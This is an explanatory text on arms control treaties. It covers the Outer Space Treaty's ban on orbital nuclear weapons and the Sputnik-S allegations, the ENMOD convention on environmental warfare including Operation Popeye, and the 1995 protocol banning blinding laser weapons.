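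American officials did not believe Russia's account of Cosmos 2553. Mallory Stewart of the State Department argued in May 2024 that radiation at the satellite's altitude was stronger than in ordinary low orbits but too weak for the accelerated testing Russia described, according to InternetUA's *«Фізику не підробиш». Як учений зі США пропонує знайти російську ядерну зброю* (2026). They suspected that the satellite was testing parts for a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, but said it was not itself a weapon. If so, it did not break Article IV. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces at a UN research institute, told Breaking Defense that he thought it was an experiment in shielding electronics. He said a link to a nuclear weapon was "nearly impossible to prove or disprove".

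The satellite remains in orbit but may no longer work. Radar data from LeoLabs and telescope observations by Slingshot Aerospace showed it spinning erratically, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

The allegation of a Russian nuclear weapon for use in space became public in February 2024, when the United States briefed Congress and its European allies. *US intelligence points to advances in Russia's nuclear capabilities*, by Barnes, Demirjian and colleagues in the New York Times, reported that officials were asking whether Russia was preparing to abandon the Outer Space Treaty. On 24 April, the UN Security Council voted on a draft resolution from the United States and Japan. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

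Most of the draft repeated what the treaty already required, so American diplomats asked why a state that intended to comply would vote against it. But the draft also called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit, which Article IV does not prohibit. Russia called the text a political stunt and said it did not go far enough. Russia and China proposed an amendment to cover weapons of every kind in space, but it failed to win enough votes. The United States and its allies have long opposed such a ban, partly because nobody has found a good way to define space weapons or verify compliance. The veto therefore shows that Russia was unwilling to accept a limit on developing orbital nuclear weapons, while denying that it was developing any, but not that it planned to break the treaty.

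### The Sputnik-S allegations

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has since officially endorsed the main claim, stating in its October 2026 report on threats in space that Russia is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). The report covers information up to July 2026, according to UA.News' *US intelligence says Russia is developing a satellite for nuclear weapons*. An official assessment carries more weight than an anonymous briefing because the agency can be held to it later. But the DIA has not published its evidence, and it describes a satellite under development without giving a launch date.

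On 23 November 2026 the broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Western intelligence services believed Russia was planning to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S before the end of the year. The satellite had supposedly stood fully built near Moscow for several years. According to warnings from early November, Russia could launch it within 60 days, or by early January 2027. The German military's space command thought a December launch was possible.

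All of this rests on anonymous sources. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, compared the German versions and found that they differed on whether Russia was able to launch, was apparently planning to launch, or was assumed by Western services to intend a launch. The exact wording of the original warnings is unknown, as is how confident the analysts were. One of the journalists described the sources as experts in Western intelligence services but did not say whether the team had seen a document or only heard about one. Bloomberg's sources separately said that reports about the satellite had circulated among some NATO countries. That makes it likely that the warnings exist, but both accounts probably come from the same intelligence.

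Russia denies it. According to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch* (2026), Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the claims were so vague and poorly attributed that they were hardly worth taking seriously, and the Russian embassy in Berlin called them "part of a propaganda campaign". Putin said in 2024 that Russia was categorically against nuclear weapons in space. These denials are weak evidence, since a government preparing such a launch would presumably deny it too.

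Podvig's objections are more useful. He thinks that Sputnik-S is the delayed second satellite in the same series as Cosmos 2553, that it would at most carry out radiation experiments, and that all signs suggest it is not ready to carry a warhead. He also called the idea of a nuclear bomb in orbit extremely stupid, and said that although this didn't rule it out, it was a reason to ask for good evidence (El País' *El satélite nuclear que Rusia tendría listo para lanzar* (2026)). His explanation fits the one new detail in the German reports, since a delayed twin of Cosmos 2553 would also have spent years in storage. The timing is also odd, because a week earlier, at a summit in Shenzhen, Putin had joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in promising talks on reducing nuclear risks.

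Nobody had reported a launch by late November 2026. Even if every detail in the German reports is correct, Russia had not yet broken the treaty, because Sputnik-S was still on the ground.

### Why a state might want one

A missile can destroy one satellite, but it is of little use against Starlink, the network of thousands of small satellites that has carried much of Ukraine's military communications. Huber counted 7,852 Starlink satellites in steady operation in March 2026. A nuclear explosion could damage many at once, though estimates of how many vary widely. Huber estimates that a single explosion would immediately reach about 20 percent of the low-orbit region, and that trapped electrons would do further damage for months or years. Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026) gives an estimate that a third of all low-orbit satellites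 would be lost within hours or days. When American researchers simulated a one-megaton explosion 500 kilometres above the South Atlantic, about 98 percent of the satellites in the low-orbit network they studied failed within a week. 24 Kanal's *Один вибух проти тисяч супутників* (2026) notes that this result depends heavily on the yield, the location and how well the satellites are shielded.

Starfish Prime showed that a missile launched from the ground can carry out such an attack without a weapon in orbit. A satellite would have an advantage mainly if an opponent could shoot down the missile on its way up, which is one reason Huber thinks effective missile defences could make orbital weapons attractive. Bleddyn Bowen, a space policy scholar at Durham University, dismissed the reports as nuclear sabre-rattling, partly because the explosion would damage Russian and Chinese satellites along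 with American ones. But Russia might lose less, because Western armies depend on satellites more than Russia's does.

### Could anyone detect a warhead in orbit?

States have always monitored the ban with national technical means, mainly ground radars and telescopes. These can show a satellite's orbit and approximate size, and whether it is manoeuvring or tumbling, but not what it carries. Intelligence services might learn more before a launch, for example by watching for the special guards and handling that a warhead requires, but they would have to persuade other governments without revealing their sources.

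A nuclear warhead gives off very little radiation of its own. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists detected one on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea from less than 100 metres away. Radiation spreads out as it travels, so at four kilometres the signal would be more than a thousand times weaker, and in orbit it would be lost among particles from the Sun, the Earth's radiation belts and deep space.

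Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, proposes using that background as a probe. In the orbit of Cosmos 2553, fast protons constantly strike the satellite. If it held a thermonuclear weapon, they would knock neutrons out of the weapon's heavy uranium casing, about 90 billion of them every six hours by his calculation. A detector 30 centimetres square, flying four kilometres away, would record only a tiny fraction:

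- Over 7.2 days the weapon would emit about 2.6 trillion neutrons, and roughly 1,200 of them would reach the detector.
- The detector would register about 0.5 percent of those that reached it, and would be blind for nearly a quarter of the time because it has to ignore protons and electrons. That leaves about five neutrons.
- If the expected count is five, the chance of recording at least one is about 99 percent. The detector also measures the direction each neutron came from, which should reduce false counts to about one in a hundred inspections.

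The method is attractive because it doesn't need the permission of the country being inspected. American, Chinese and Russian satellites have already passed within four to ten kilometres of one another without a serious crisis. But so far the method exists only as a calculation, and it depends on the intense proton radiation at that height. A warhead in a lower orbit, where most satellites fly, would produce far fewer neutrons. For the method to work, the warhead would also have to be a thermonuclear weapon with the kind of casing Danagoulian assumes.

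Huber considers a harder case, in which a state hides a warhead among thousands of ordinary satellites. An inspecting satellite would fire a narrow beam of high-energy photons at each one. The photons would split atoms in a warhead's uranium or plutonium and release neutrons. A satellite without a warhead would also release some neutrons, but the explosives around a warhead's core slow many of its neutrons down, so slow neutrons would reveal the warhead.

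Checking all 7,852 Starlink satellites over five years would take 69 inspecting satellites that fly alongside their targets, with a 90 percent chance of finding a single warhead. Checking a random tenth would take 17. Each hidden warhead would then have a 9 percent chance of discovery (a 10 percent chance of inspection times a 90 percent chance of detection), so a state hiding five would face about a 37 percent chance that inspectors found at least one. The beam would add less than 1 percent to the radiation a satellite absorbs naturally in five years. However, no one has flown a suitable laser, and Huber assumes that the satellites' owners have agreed to the inspections. Countries that agreed to this could also allow inspections before launch, which would be cheaper but would again expose the secrets that made inspection unacceptable in the 1960s.

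### What a breach would do to the treaty

Russia has not given the one year's notice required to leave the Outer Space Treaty. Some lawyers would argue that the orbital ban would bind Russia even after it left, because nearly sixty years of consistent practice have made the ban customary law. If Russia launched a nuclear-armed satellite while still a party, it would be in material breach of the treaty under any interpretation.

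As with other weapons bans, the legal remedy for a violation is to suspend the treaty. Suspension would do little for the United States, because putting nuclear weapons in orbit would endanger its own satellites. Most governments would also want to keep the rest of the treaty, because it prohibits states from claiming territory on the Moon and makes them liable for damage their spacecraft cause.

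States would more likely respond with weapons that Article IV already allows. The DIA believes there would be almost no effective way to counter a nuclear-armed satellite once it was in orbit. Meduza reports that a representative of the German military's cyber command has proposed developing weapons that can disable satellites, including nuclear-armed ones, because protecting German systems would cost too much. Conventional weapons of this kind would be legal, and they could also be used against any other satellite.

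All of this assumes that others could prove the breach. If Russia launched Sputnik-S and described it as a scientific satellite, the United States might accuse Russia of a breach and Russia would deny it, as happened over Cosmos 2553. The treaty has no body to decide who is right, and Russia can veto any finding by the Security Council. Exploding the warhead would remove the doubt and also break the Partial Test Ban Treaty. China, which abstained on the 2024 resolution, has never joined that treaty, so Article IV is the main treaty rule that keeps its warheads out of orbit.

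## The ban on environmental modification as a weapon

The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) prohibits states from manipulating natural processes such as rainfall or ocean currents as weapons against one another. Before the ban, the United States had secretly used cloud seeding as a weapon over Southeast Asia, and anger in the Senate over that programme helped start the negotiations.

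### Operation Popeye

North Vietnam sent troops and supplies south through Laos on unpaved roads that turned to mud every year in the summer monsoon. In 1966 the Pentagon's research office proposed making the mud last longer. Aircraft would drop burning cartridges of silver iodide or lead iodide into rising clouds, where the particles would make very cold water droplets freeze. Freezing releases heat, so the cloud would rise faster and draw in more moist air before its water fell as rain.

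A cloud-seeding trial over Laos in October 1966 involved 56 seedings, and the Pentagon reported that more than 85 percent of the clouds responded well. Regular flights began on 20 March 1967 and ended on 5 July 1972. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Weather Modification* (1974) includes a formerly top secret briefing by officers that gives totals of 2,602 flights and 47,409 cartridges. Crews flew mostly over Laos, and for shorter periods over parts of North Vietnam, South Vietnam and Cambodia. They hoped to soften roads, cause landslides and wash out river crossings.

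Nobody established how much rain the seeding added. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated increases of up to 30 percent in limited areas, but there were too few rain gauges to check. The agency worked partly from the number of cartridges dropped, so its estimate partly assumed that seeding worked. Sensors in eastern Laos counted more than 9,000 enemy movements a week in early April 1971 and fewer than 900 by the end of June, but the monsoon slowed traffic every year, and one of the two steepest weekly falls in June came during a typhoon. The briefing officer called the results "limited and unverifiable". Dennis Doolin, a Pentagon official responsible for East Asia, said that a person on the ground would not notice the difference between 21 inches of rain and 23.

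### Exposure and the Senate's draft treaty

The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson revealed the programme on 16 March 1971. According to *Weather Modification and War*, by Science for the People, an American movement of activist scientists, two members of Congress then spent ten months writing to officials without result. Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island also asked about it. After three months John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, whose office had proposed the programme, told him only that the information was classified. Pell published the correspondence, and two months later he and 13 other senators introduced a resolution against environmental warfare and research into it.

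In April 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States had "never engaged in that type of activity over North Vietnam". The Texas Observer (1972) pointed out that he had not mentioned Laos or Cambodia. In January 1974 Laird wrote to the committee that he had just learned of flights over North Vietnam too, in 1967 and 1968. Doolin had first heard of the programme from Anderson's column, although Southeast Asia was part of his job.

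In July 1973 the Senate voted by more than 80 votes to 10 for a revised resolution, which urged the government to negotiate a treaty and included a draft. The draft prohibited any use of environmental modification as a weapon, however small, and research directed at it. The Nixon administration did not take up the proposal, and Pell blamed the Pentagon, which he said wanted to keep its options open.

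Some of the opposition was reasonable. Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a ban on military research would hurt civilian work, since the armed forces lent aircraft for drought relief and storm studies. He also thought that temporary, limited changes to the weather should stay legal because they were no worse than other ways of fighting. Doolin made a similar point about an imagined enemy, saying "I would rather he stopped me with a rainstorm" than with bombs.

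### How the ban narrowed

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to discuss environmental warfare privately. Soon afterwards, the Soviet Union surprised the Americans by submitting its own draft treaty to the United Nations. The draft would have banned both developing and using environmental modification techniques. Its examples of such techniques included burning vegetation and flooding land, which armies had done for centuries.

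American officials wanted a narrower treaty. They had concluded that changing the weather had limited military uses, so the United States would lose little by giving up large-scale methods, but the Defense Department wanted to keep the ability to produce fog or rain for tactical purposes. In 1974 it therefore specified that a treaty should cover only effects that were "long-lasting, widespread or severe". In August 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The drafts contained almost the same phrase and reflected the American position much more than the Soviet one.

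Several countries tried to remove the threshold or asked for more realistic examples of what the treaty would prohibit. They won some clarifications, but the threshold stayed. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, the General Assembly approved the text in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. ENMOD opened for signature in May 1977 and entered into force in October 1978.

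### The definition and the threshold

Article II defines an environmental modification technique as one that changes the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". The definition covers changes to living things, rock, water and air. The word "deliberate" excludes side effects, so an army does not breach ENMOD if its shells accidentally start a forest fire.

Using such a technique is illegal only if it meets three conditions, which the ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), a legal factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets out. The use must be military or otherwise hostile, it must cause destruction, damage or injury to another party to the convention, and its effects must be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators recorded what they meant by those words in a separate set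 of understandings:

- **Widespread** means covering an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- **Long-lasting** means continuing for months, or about a season.
- **Severe** means seriously or significantly disrupting or harming human life, natural and economic resources, or other assets.

The understandings are not part of the treaty's text, but governments have relied on them ever since. They also list events that would normally meet the threshold if a state caused them for hostile purposes, among them earthquakes, tsunamis, and changes in weather patterns, ocean currents or the ozone layer.

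ENMOD does not prohibit research, development or testing. It does not protect states that have not joined, or people whose own government uses environmental modification against them.

### A rainstorm and a drought

Suppose an army seeds one cloud above a mountain road. The shower lasts half an hour, which the Pentagon gave as the normal duration. It soaks 20 square kilometres and closes the road for a day. ENMOD would probably permit this, because the area is far too small to be widespread, the effect is far too short to be long-lasting, and a day's delay is hardly severe.

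The Pentagon thought the biggest storm it could make, by continuously seeding groups of clouds in ideal conditions, would be about 20 miles (32 kilometres) across. Such a storm would cover roughly 800 square kilometres, which is enough to count as widespread. It would last six hours at most, but the treaty covers effects that are "widespread, long-lasting or severe", so an effect needs to meet only one of the three tests. If the storm washed away another party's bridges, there would be a good case that the treaty had been breached.

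The list of events complicates both examples because it includes changes in clouds and rainfall. Read literally, it could cover even the small shower, but the negotiators probably had larger changes in mind. In 1976 the Dutch delegate tried to think of hostile acts that the treaty would still allow and came up with making or clearing fog, diverting a creek near a border, and similar small activities.

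A man-made drought is a much easier case. If a state kept rain from 50,000 square kilometres of farmland for a growing season and the crops failed, the effects would be widespread, long-lasting and severe, and any one of these would be enough to meet the treaty's threshold. Proving the cause would be difficult. The Pentagon told senators that rainfall in the region varied more from year to year than cloud seeding could change it, so a government accusing its enemy of causing a drought would first have to show that the drought was not natural.

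Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, also from 1977, prohibits methods of warfare that are intended or expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment. Damage must meet all three tests, and the protocol's negotiators understood "long-term" to mean a decade or more. A drought that ruined one harvest would therefore meet ENMOD's threshold but not the protocol's, unless the land took many years to recover. The protocol is broader in other ways. It covers damage that an army expects but does not intend, and it applies whether or not the attacker manipulated a natural process.

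### Peaceful use and the complaints procedure

Article III does not restrict peaceful environmental modification and commits the parties to share scientific information about it. ENMOD therefore does not stop governments from seeding clouds for farmers or trying to cool the climate for peaceful purposes. The parties to the biodiversity convention later took up the subject of climate cooling. ENMOD also does not apply if one country's peaceful rainmaking leaves a neighbour short of water. Taubenfeld had warned the senators that such disputes might destabilise peace more than the use of weather as a weapon in wartime.

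A party that suspects another of a violation is supposed to consult it. Any party can also ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a committee of experts, which can establish facts and give technical opinions but cannot rule that a state has broken the treaty. A party may also complain to the Security Council, which can investigate. If the Council decides that a violation has endangered a party, the others must help that party on request.

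No party appears ever to have convened the committee or lodged a formal complaint.

### The Kuwaiti oil fires

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi forces released large amounts of oil into the Persian Gulf, then set fire to hundreds of oil wells as they retreated from Kuwait. Iraq had signed ENMOD but not ratified it, so governments argued over whether the same acts would have breached the treaty if a party had committed them.

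The damage from Iraq's oil fires would easily have passed the threshold, but states disagreed about whether the fires met the definition in Article II. Argentina called them a clear-cut example of what ENMOD prohibits, and at least three other states agreed. The opposing view was that the fires were ordinary arson on an enormous scale. Iraq had damaged the environment, but it had not used a natural process as a weapon, as it would have by causing an earthquake or a storm.

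At their second review conference, in 1992, the parties to ENMOD only partly settled whether the treaty covers simple methods. They agreed that using herbicides in war is illegal if it upsets the ecological balance of a region and so causes widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. The American delegate had accepted this point in 1976, when Britain asked about herbicides during the negotiations. Canada's delegate objected that some governments accepted that ENMOD covered herbicides, which any crop-dusting aircraft can spread, yet still described it as a treaty about exotic technologies yet to be invented. Those governments did not change their position, and the conference adopted no general rule on simple methods such as fire.

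Canada's argument was stronger. Spraying a forest does not set off any larger natural force, so if herbicides count as manipulating natural processes, it is hard to see why deliberately burning the forest would not. But the parties have never agreed to that reading.

The first review conference, in 1984, only reaffirmed the definition. In 2013 the Secretary-General asked states whether to hold a third, but according to the ICRC fewer than the required ten said yes. UNODA counts 78 parties to the convention, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Britain and Ukraine. Another 16 states have signed but not ratified it.

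### Restraint, or nothing worth using?

No state is known to have attacked another with artificial storms, droughts or earthquakes since 1977, but this is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. Operation Popeye stayed secret for four years even though some 1,400 people had clearance to know about it, and its crews filed ordinary weather reports as cover. A similar operation today could also be legal if it were small enough.

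Still, the best explanation is that nobody had a weapon worth using. Popeye needed clouds already close to raining and an enemy who depended on dirt roads, and even then its own officers could not show that it worked. Stormfury, an American project to weaken hurricanes by seeding them, failed because most hurricanes contain too little of the very cold water that seeding freezes. The Polish arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat complained in 1982 that ENMOD's examples were things no rational army would do, since the effects could not be confined to the enemy, while the treaty did not ban some smaller, more usable techniques.

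The history of civilian research supports this explanation. Changnon and Lambright report in *The Rise and Fall of Federal Weather Modification Policy* that annual American funding for weather modification halved after 1978, and that many scientists and most government decision-makers had come to doubt the technology. ENMOD explicitly protects peaceful research, so it cannot easily explain the cuts. A 1996 paper for the US Air Force speculated about "artificial weather" made from clouds of microscopic computers, but acknowledged that the technology did not exist.

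Political restraint probably mattered more before the treaty than after it. The United States stopped rainmaking over North Vietnam when it halted the bombing there in November 1968, and did not restart it when the bombing resumed. It ended the whole programme in July 1972, five years before it signed ENMOD. The New York Times had reported on the programme two days earlier, but the article may not have been the reason.

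The convention has been least effective against methods that work. In June 2023 the destruction of the Kakhovka Dam in Ukraine flooded a large area downstream. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Both countries are parties to ENMOD. If Russia destroyed the dam to flood the land below, that would be a breach under the broad reading of Article II. Under the narrow reading it would be an ordinary attack on a dam, which other laws of war restrict. A complaint under ENMOD would have gone to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

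## The ban on blinding laser weapons

In October 1995 states added a fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, prohibiting laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Unlike cloud seeding, which had never proved its value as a weapon, these lasers worked, and two models were on sale or close to production when delegates met in Vienna. Human Rights Watch later used the protocol as its model for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, but critics argue that states gave up very little.

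### The weapons of the early 1990s

The eye is vulnerable to lasers because it focuses light onto a tiny spot on the retina. A beam too weak to burn skin can destroy the central retina, which people need for reading and recognising faces, and surgeons cannot repair the damage. Near-infrared beams are invisible, so the victim gets no warning. Goldblat calls protection "virtually impossible" in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*. Goggles would have to block every wavelength an enemy might use, including those the wearer needs in order to see.

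Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse. Binoculars that magnify seven times can send about 49 times (seven squared) as much of the beam into the eye, so a laser that blinds the naked eye at several hundred metres can blind someone using binoculars at several kilometres.

The American weapon closest to production was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which soldiers would have mounted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to find and jam enemy optical equipment, but an Army legal review, which Human Rights Watch obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, showed that it could burn out retinas at up to 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reported that the Army had awarded a $12 million contract for the first 20 units, part of a programme worth about $250 million.

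American troops had already taken two similar prototypes, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. In January 1995 the Marines took experimental lasers to Somalia, where their commander, Anthony Zinni, would not let them dazzle anyone. Instead, they used one to frighten a crowd by projecting a spot of light onto a man's chest.

China's state arms company, Norinco, was openly selling the ZM-87, a 33-kilogram laser gun. According to its sales leaflet, one major use was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, especially anyone aiming through an optical instrument. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that the makers claimed it could injure eyes two to three kilometres away.

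Britain had gone further in the early 1980s by fitting warships with a laser called the Laser Dazzle Sight. Government papers released in 2013 show that the navy took it to the Falklands War in 1982 to dazzle Argentine pilots but did not use it.

The evidence that anyone had used such a weapon in battle was weak. Ratnasabapathy describes an American soldier in the Gulf War who was looking through a rangefinder when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost his sight. The Red Cross counted him among the first known victims of blinding lasers, but an ordinary military rangefinder could have caused the same injury. Reports of laser weapons in the Iran–Iraq war and the former Yugoslavia were unsubstantiated.

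### From a failed resolution to a draft protocol

Sweden proposed a ban as early as 1973, according to Arkin, but the effort that succeeded began in 1986. That year, Sweden and Switzerland submitted a resolution to an international Red Cross conference, suggesting that existing law already prohibited using lasers to blind soldiers. A few states interested in the weapons opposed the resolution, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference adopted only a general appeal for care in developing new weapons. Sweden raised the subject twice at the UN General Assembly and met the same indifference.

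Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the ICRC, took part in what followed and described it in detail. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recounts how the ICRC began searching military journals for evidence that the weapons were real. When it found some, it held four meetings of experts:

- In June 1989 weapons engineers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers discussed whether armies were likely to build the weapons and whether the law already covered them.
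- In May and June 1990 specialists studied how battlefield lasers damage the eye.
- In November 1990 doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries. The ICRC held this meeting because opponents of a ban argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead, and that blindness was no worse than other wounds.
- In April 1991 the scientists met 37 officials from 22 countries, who attended in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding, but the great majority wanted a specific rule and suggested adding a protocol to the CCW.

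Governments remained reluctant to ban the lasers. Many officials accepted that the law should protect civilians but doubted that it should limit how badly soldiers may injure each other in battle. The lasers were also hard to condemn on the usual grounds, because they did not kill and soldiers could aim them precisely.

An opportunity came in 1993, when public anger over landmines led France to ask for a conference to review the CCW. Sweden pressed the other states until they agreed to a mandate that also let the conference consider new protocols. In August 1994 Sweden and the ICRC each submitted a text. The ICRC's would have banned blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but several governments would accept only a ban limited to lasers. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, and the United States was the only country to oppose it outright.

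Since the conference was likely to work by consensus, American opposition could have stopped the protocol. Michael Matheson of the State Department told the January meeting that the difficulties the protocol would create for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. The next month, President Clinton wrote to members of Congress that time spent on lasers would distract from landmines.

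### The American reversal

In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American programmes for laser weapons, several of them previously unknown to the public, and called for an end to research on all tactical lasers that could blind people. The ICRC had meanwhile won the support of medical associations and veterans' groups, and blinded American veterans were among those who called for a ban. Doswald-Beck credits the report, the press coverage and the ICRC's contacts with prompting a high-level review in the Pentagon. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, urging a ban on deliberate blinding.

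Arkin describes an intense and often emotional debate inside the Pentagon that summer. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, Perry announced that the Defense Department would prohibit lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations. In the same statement, he defended every other military use of lasers. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding, legal or not, made many people uncomfortable and met "no ascertainable military requirements".

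The Army awarded the LCMS production contract around the time of Perry's announcement, which suggests it did not think the new policy covered a weapon officially meant for use against optics. On 5 October, in the middle of the Vienna conference, the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the programme, and it announced the cancellation a week later. At the press briefing, the Pentagon did not make clear whether LCMS came under the new prohibition, but it mentioned the chance to stop "a new and dangerous weapon" from spreading.

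China had not taken a position before the conference, but on 26 September its delegate said that China was ready to negotiate. Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German ambassador who chaired the talks, set aside four half-day sessions for lasers so as not to delay the work on landmines. On the evening of 3 October a small group of states agreed on the most difficult passages and presented them to the others as the only possible compromise. Fifteen governments made statements about the result, and many of them regretted that it was not stricter. The conference adopted the protocol by consensus on 13 October. The landmine talks broke down, so the protocol was the only agreement the Vienna conference produced that autumn.

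### What the four articles say

Article 1 of the CCW Review Conference's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. The ban covers only damage to "unenhanced vision". The article also forbids transferring such weapons to anyone, including other parties to the protocol.

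The words "specifically designed" came from Perry's policy, and delegates read them differently. The French thought "specifically" meant "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. The British preferred "primarily". The Americans said the word covered a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions. The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American reading into the article, so giving a blinding weapon a second use does not exempt it from the ban.

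The test still depends on what the designers intended. A rangefinder that can blind people is legal because its purpose is to measure distance. LCMS was harder to classify because its official function was to attack optical equipment, but it could blind people up to a kilometre away, and the Army's legal review had not ruled out using it to do so.

"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The American delegation chose the phrase to keep lasers that attack optical systems outside the ban. Read literally, Article 1 therefore does not cover a weapon designed to blind only people looking through binoculars or a gunsight. Campaigners in Vienna said this exemption left blinding lasers entirely unregulated. They overstated this, since most lasers powerful enough to blind people through binoculars also blind the naked eye at shorter range. However, a manufacturer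 could claim that blinding the naked eye was unintended.

Article 2 began as a ban on using any laser beam to blind people as a method of warfare. The British and American governments objected that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the conference should worry about the victims of blinding, not about potential war criminals, and proposed a ban on ordering soldiers to blind people. China thought this was too weak because it would not cover a soldier who blinded someone on his own initiative. The final article requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training their troops. It covers every military laser, but it is much weaker than a ban because each government judges what is feasible.

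Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this cannot excuse aiming a laser at a person with binoculars, because the beam blinds the person directly without harming the binoculars, so the injury is not incidental. Her reading of Article 3 is persuasive, but Article 3 is only an exemption, and a state could still argue that nothing in Article 1 prohibited the weapon.

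Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, seriously disabling loss of vision, equivalent to sight worse than 20/200, which means a person cannot read at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can read at 200. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have excluded more injuries. John Marshall, a British expert on laser injuries, advised the delegates not to use a number, because the scale measures blurred vision, as in cataract patients, whereas a laser destroys part of the retina. A few delegations insisted on a figure so that states could tell whether someone had broken the rule, and one said that its weapons designers needed it.

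The figure applies to sight with both eyes, so a soldier who loses one eye but sees well with the other is not blind under Article 4. The American soldier's injury in the Gulf War may fall outside both definitions. He was holding the rangefinder to his left eye, and if he lost sight only in that eye, his injury would not meet the Article 4 definition. His vision was also not "unenhanced", because he was looking through an optical instrument.

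### What the protocol leaves out

States may develop, make and keep blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that a ban would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The conference's final declaration recognised the need for a "total prohibition" and listed production and stockpiling as subjects for later conferences, but the parties have not added a ban on either to the protocol.

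The protocol also permits dazzlers, which blind people for seconds or minutes. But a laser that dazzles at one distance can blind permanently at a shorter one. If a beam spreads steadily as it travels, the light falling on the eye is 25 times as intense at 200 metres as at a kilometre. American troops later used dazzlers to warn drivers approaching checkpoints in Iraq, and some accidentally injured fellow soldiers' eyes.

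The protocol also allows laser attacks on cameras, sensors and satellites. In 2022 Russia's deputy prime minister, Yuri Borisov, said that the Peresvet laser could blind reconnaissance satellites at altitudes of up to 1,500 kilometres. His claim is unconfirmed, but using the laser this way would not breach the protocol.

Nobody checks whether states comply with the ban. Austria proposed a short article requiring parties to consult each other about problems, and India supported it, but the delegates ran out of time. The parent convention had the same weakness. The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* records that China complained when it signed in 1981 that the lack of verification weakened the convention's "binding force". France and Italy expressed similar regrets. In 2006 the parties agreed on a procedure for consultation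 and reporting, but it gives nobody the right to inspect.

It is also uncertain when the protocol applies. The CCW originally covered only wars between states and some wars of national liberation. The delegates in Vienna agreed that the laser ban should extend to civil wars, but they had planned to copy the wording from the landmine protocol, and they left it out when the talks on that protocol failed. In 2001 the parties amended the convention to cover civil wars. By March 2025, 90 states had accepted the amendment, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*.

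Whether the protocol applies in peacetime is a separate problem. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use* lists declarations by 13 states, including Germany, Canada and Australia, that they will also apply it in peacetime or in all circumstances. Britain made a similar commitment, but China, Russia and the United States did not.

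### Parties and incidents since 1998

The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, six months after Hungary became the twentieth state to ratify it. The United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes* listed 111 parties in November 2025. China joined in November 1998 and Russia in 1999, but the United States did not join until January 2009. Iran spoke in favour of a ban in 1994 but has never joined, and neither have North Korea and South Korea.

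Ships and ground stations have aimed lasers at foreign crews many times since 1995. The table lists some of the best-known accusations.

| Date | Target | Accused | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | Canadian helicopter off the Pacific coast | Russian merchant ship | Eye injuries to a Canadian pilot and an American officer |
| March 2003 | American helicopters near the Korean border | North Korea | No injuries |
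| April 2018 | American transport aircraft at Djibouti | Chinese base | Minor eye injuries to two airmen |
| February 2020 | American patrol aircraft west of Guam | Chinese destroyer | No injuries reported |
| February 2022 | Australian patrol aircraft north of Australia | Chinese warship | No injuries reported |
| February 2023 | Philippine coast guard ship | Chinese coast guard | Temporary blindness among the crew |
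| July 2025 | German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea | Chinese warship | Crew abandoned the flight |
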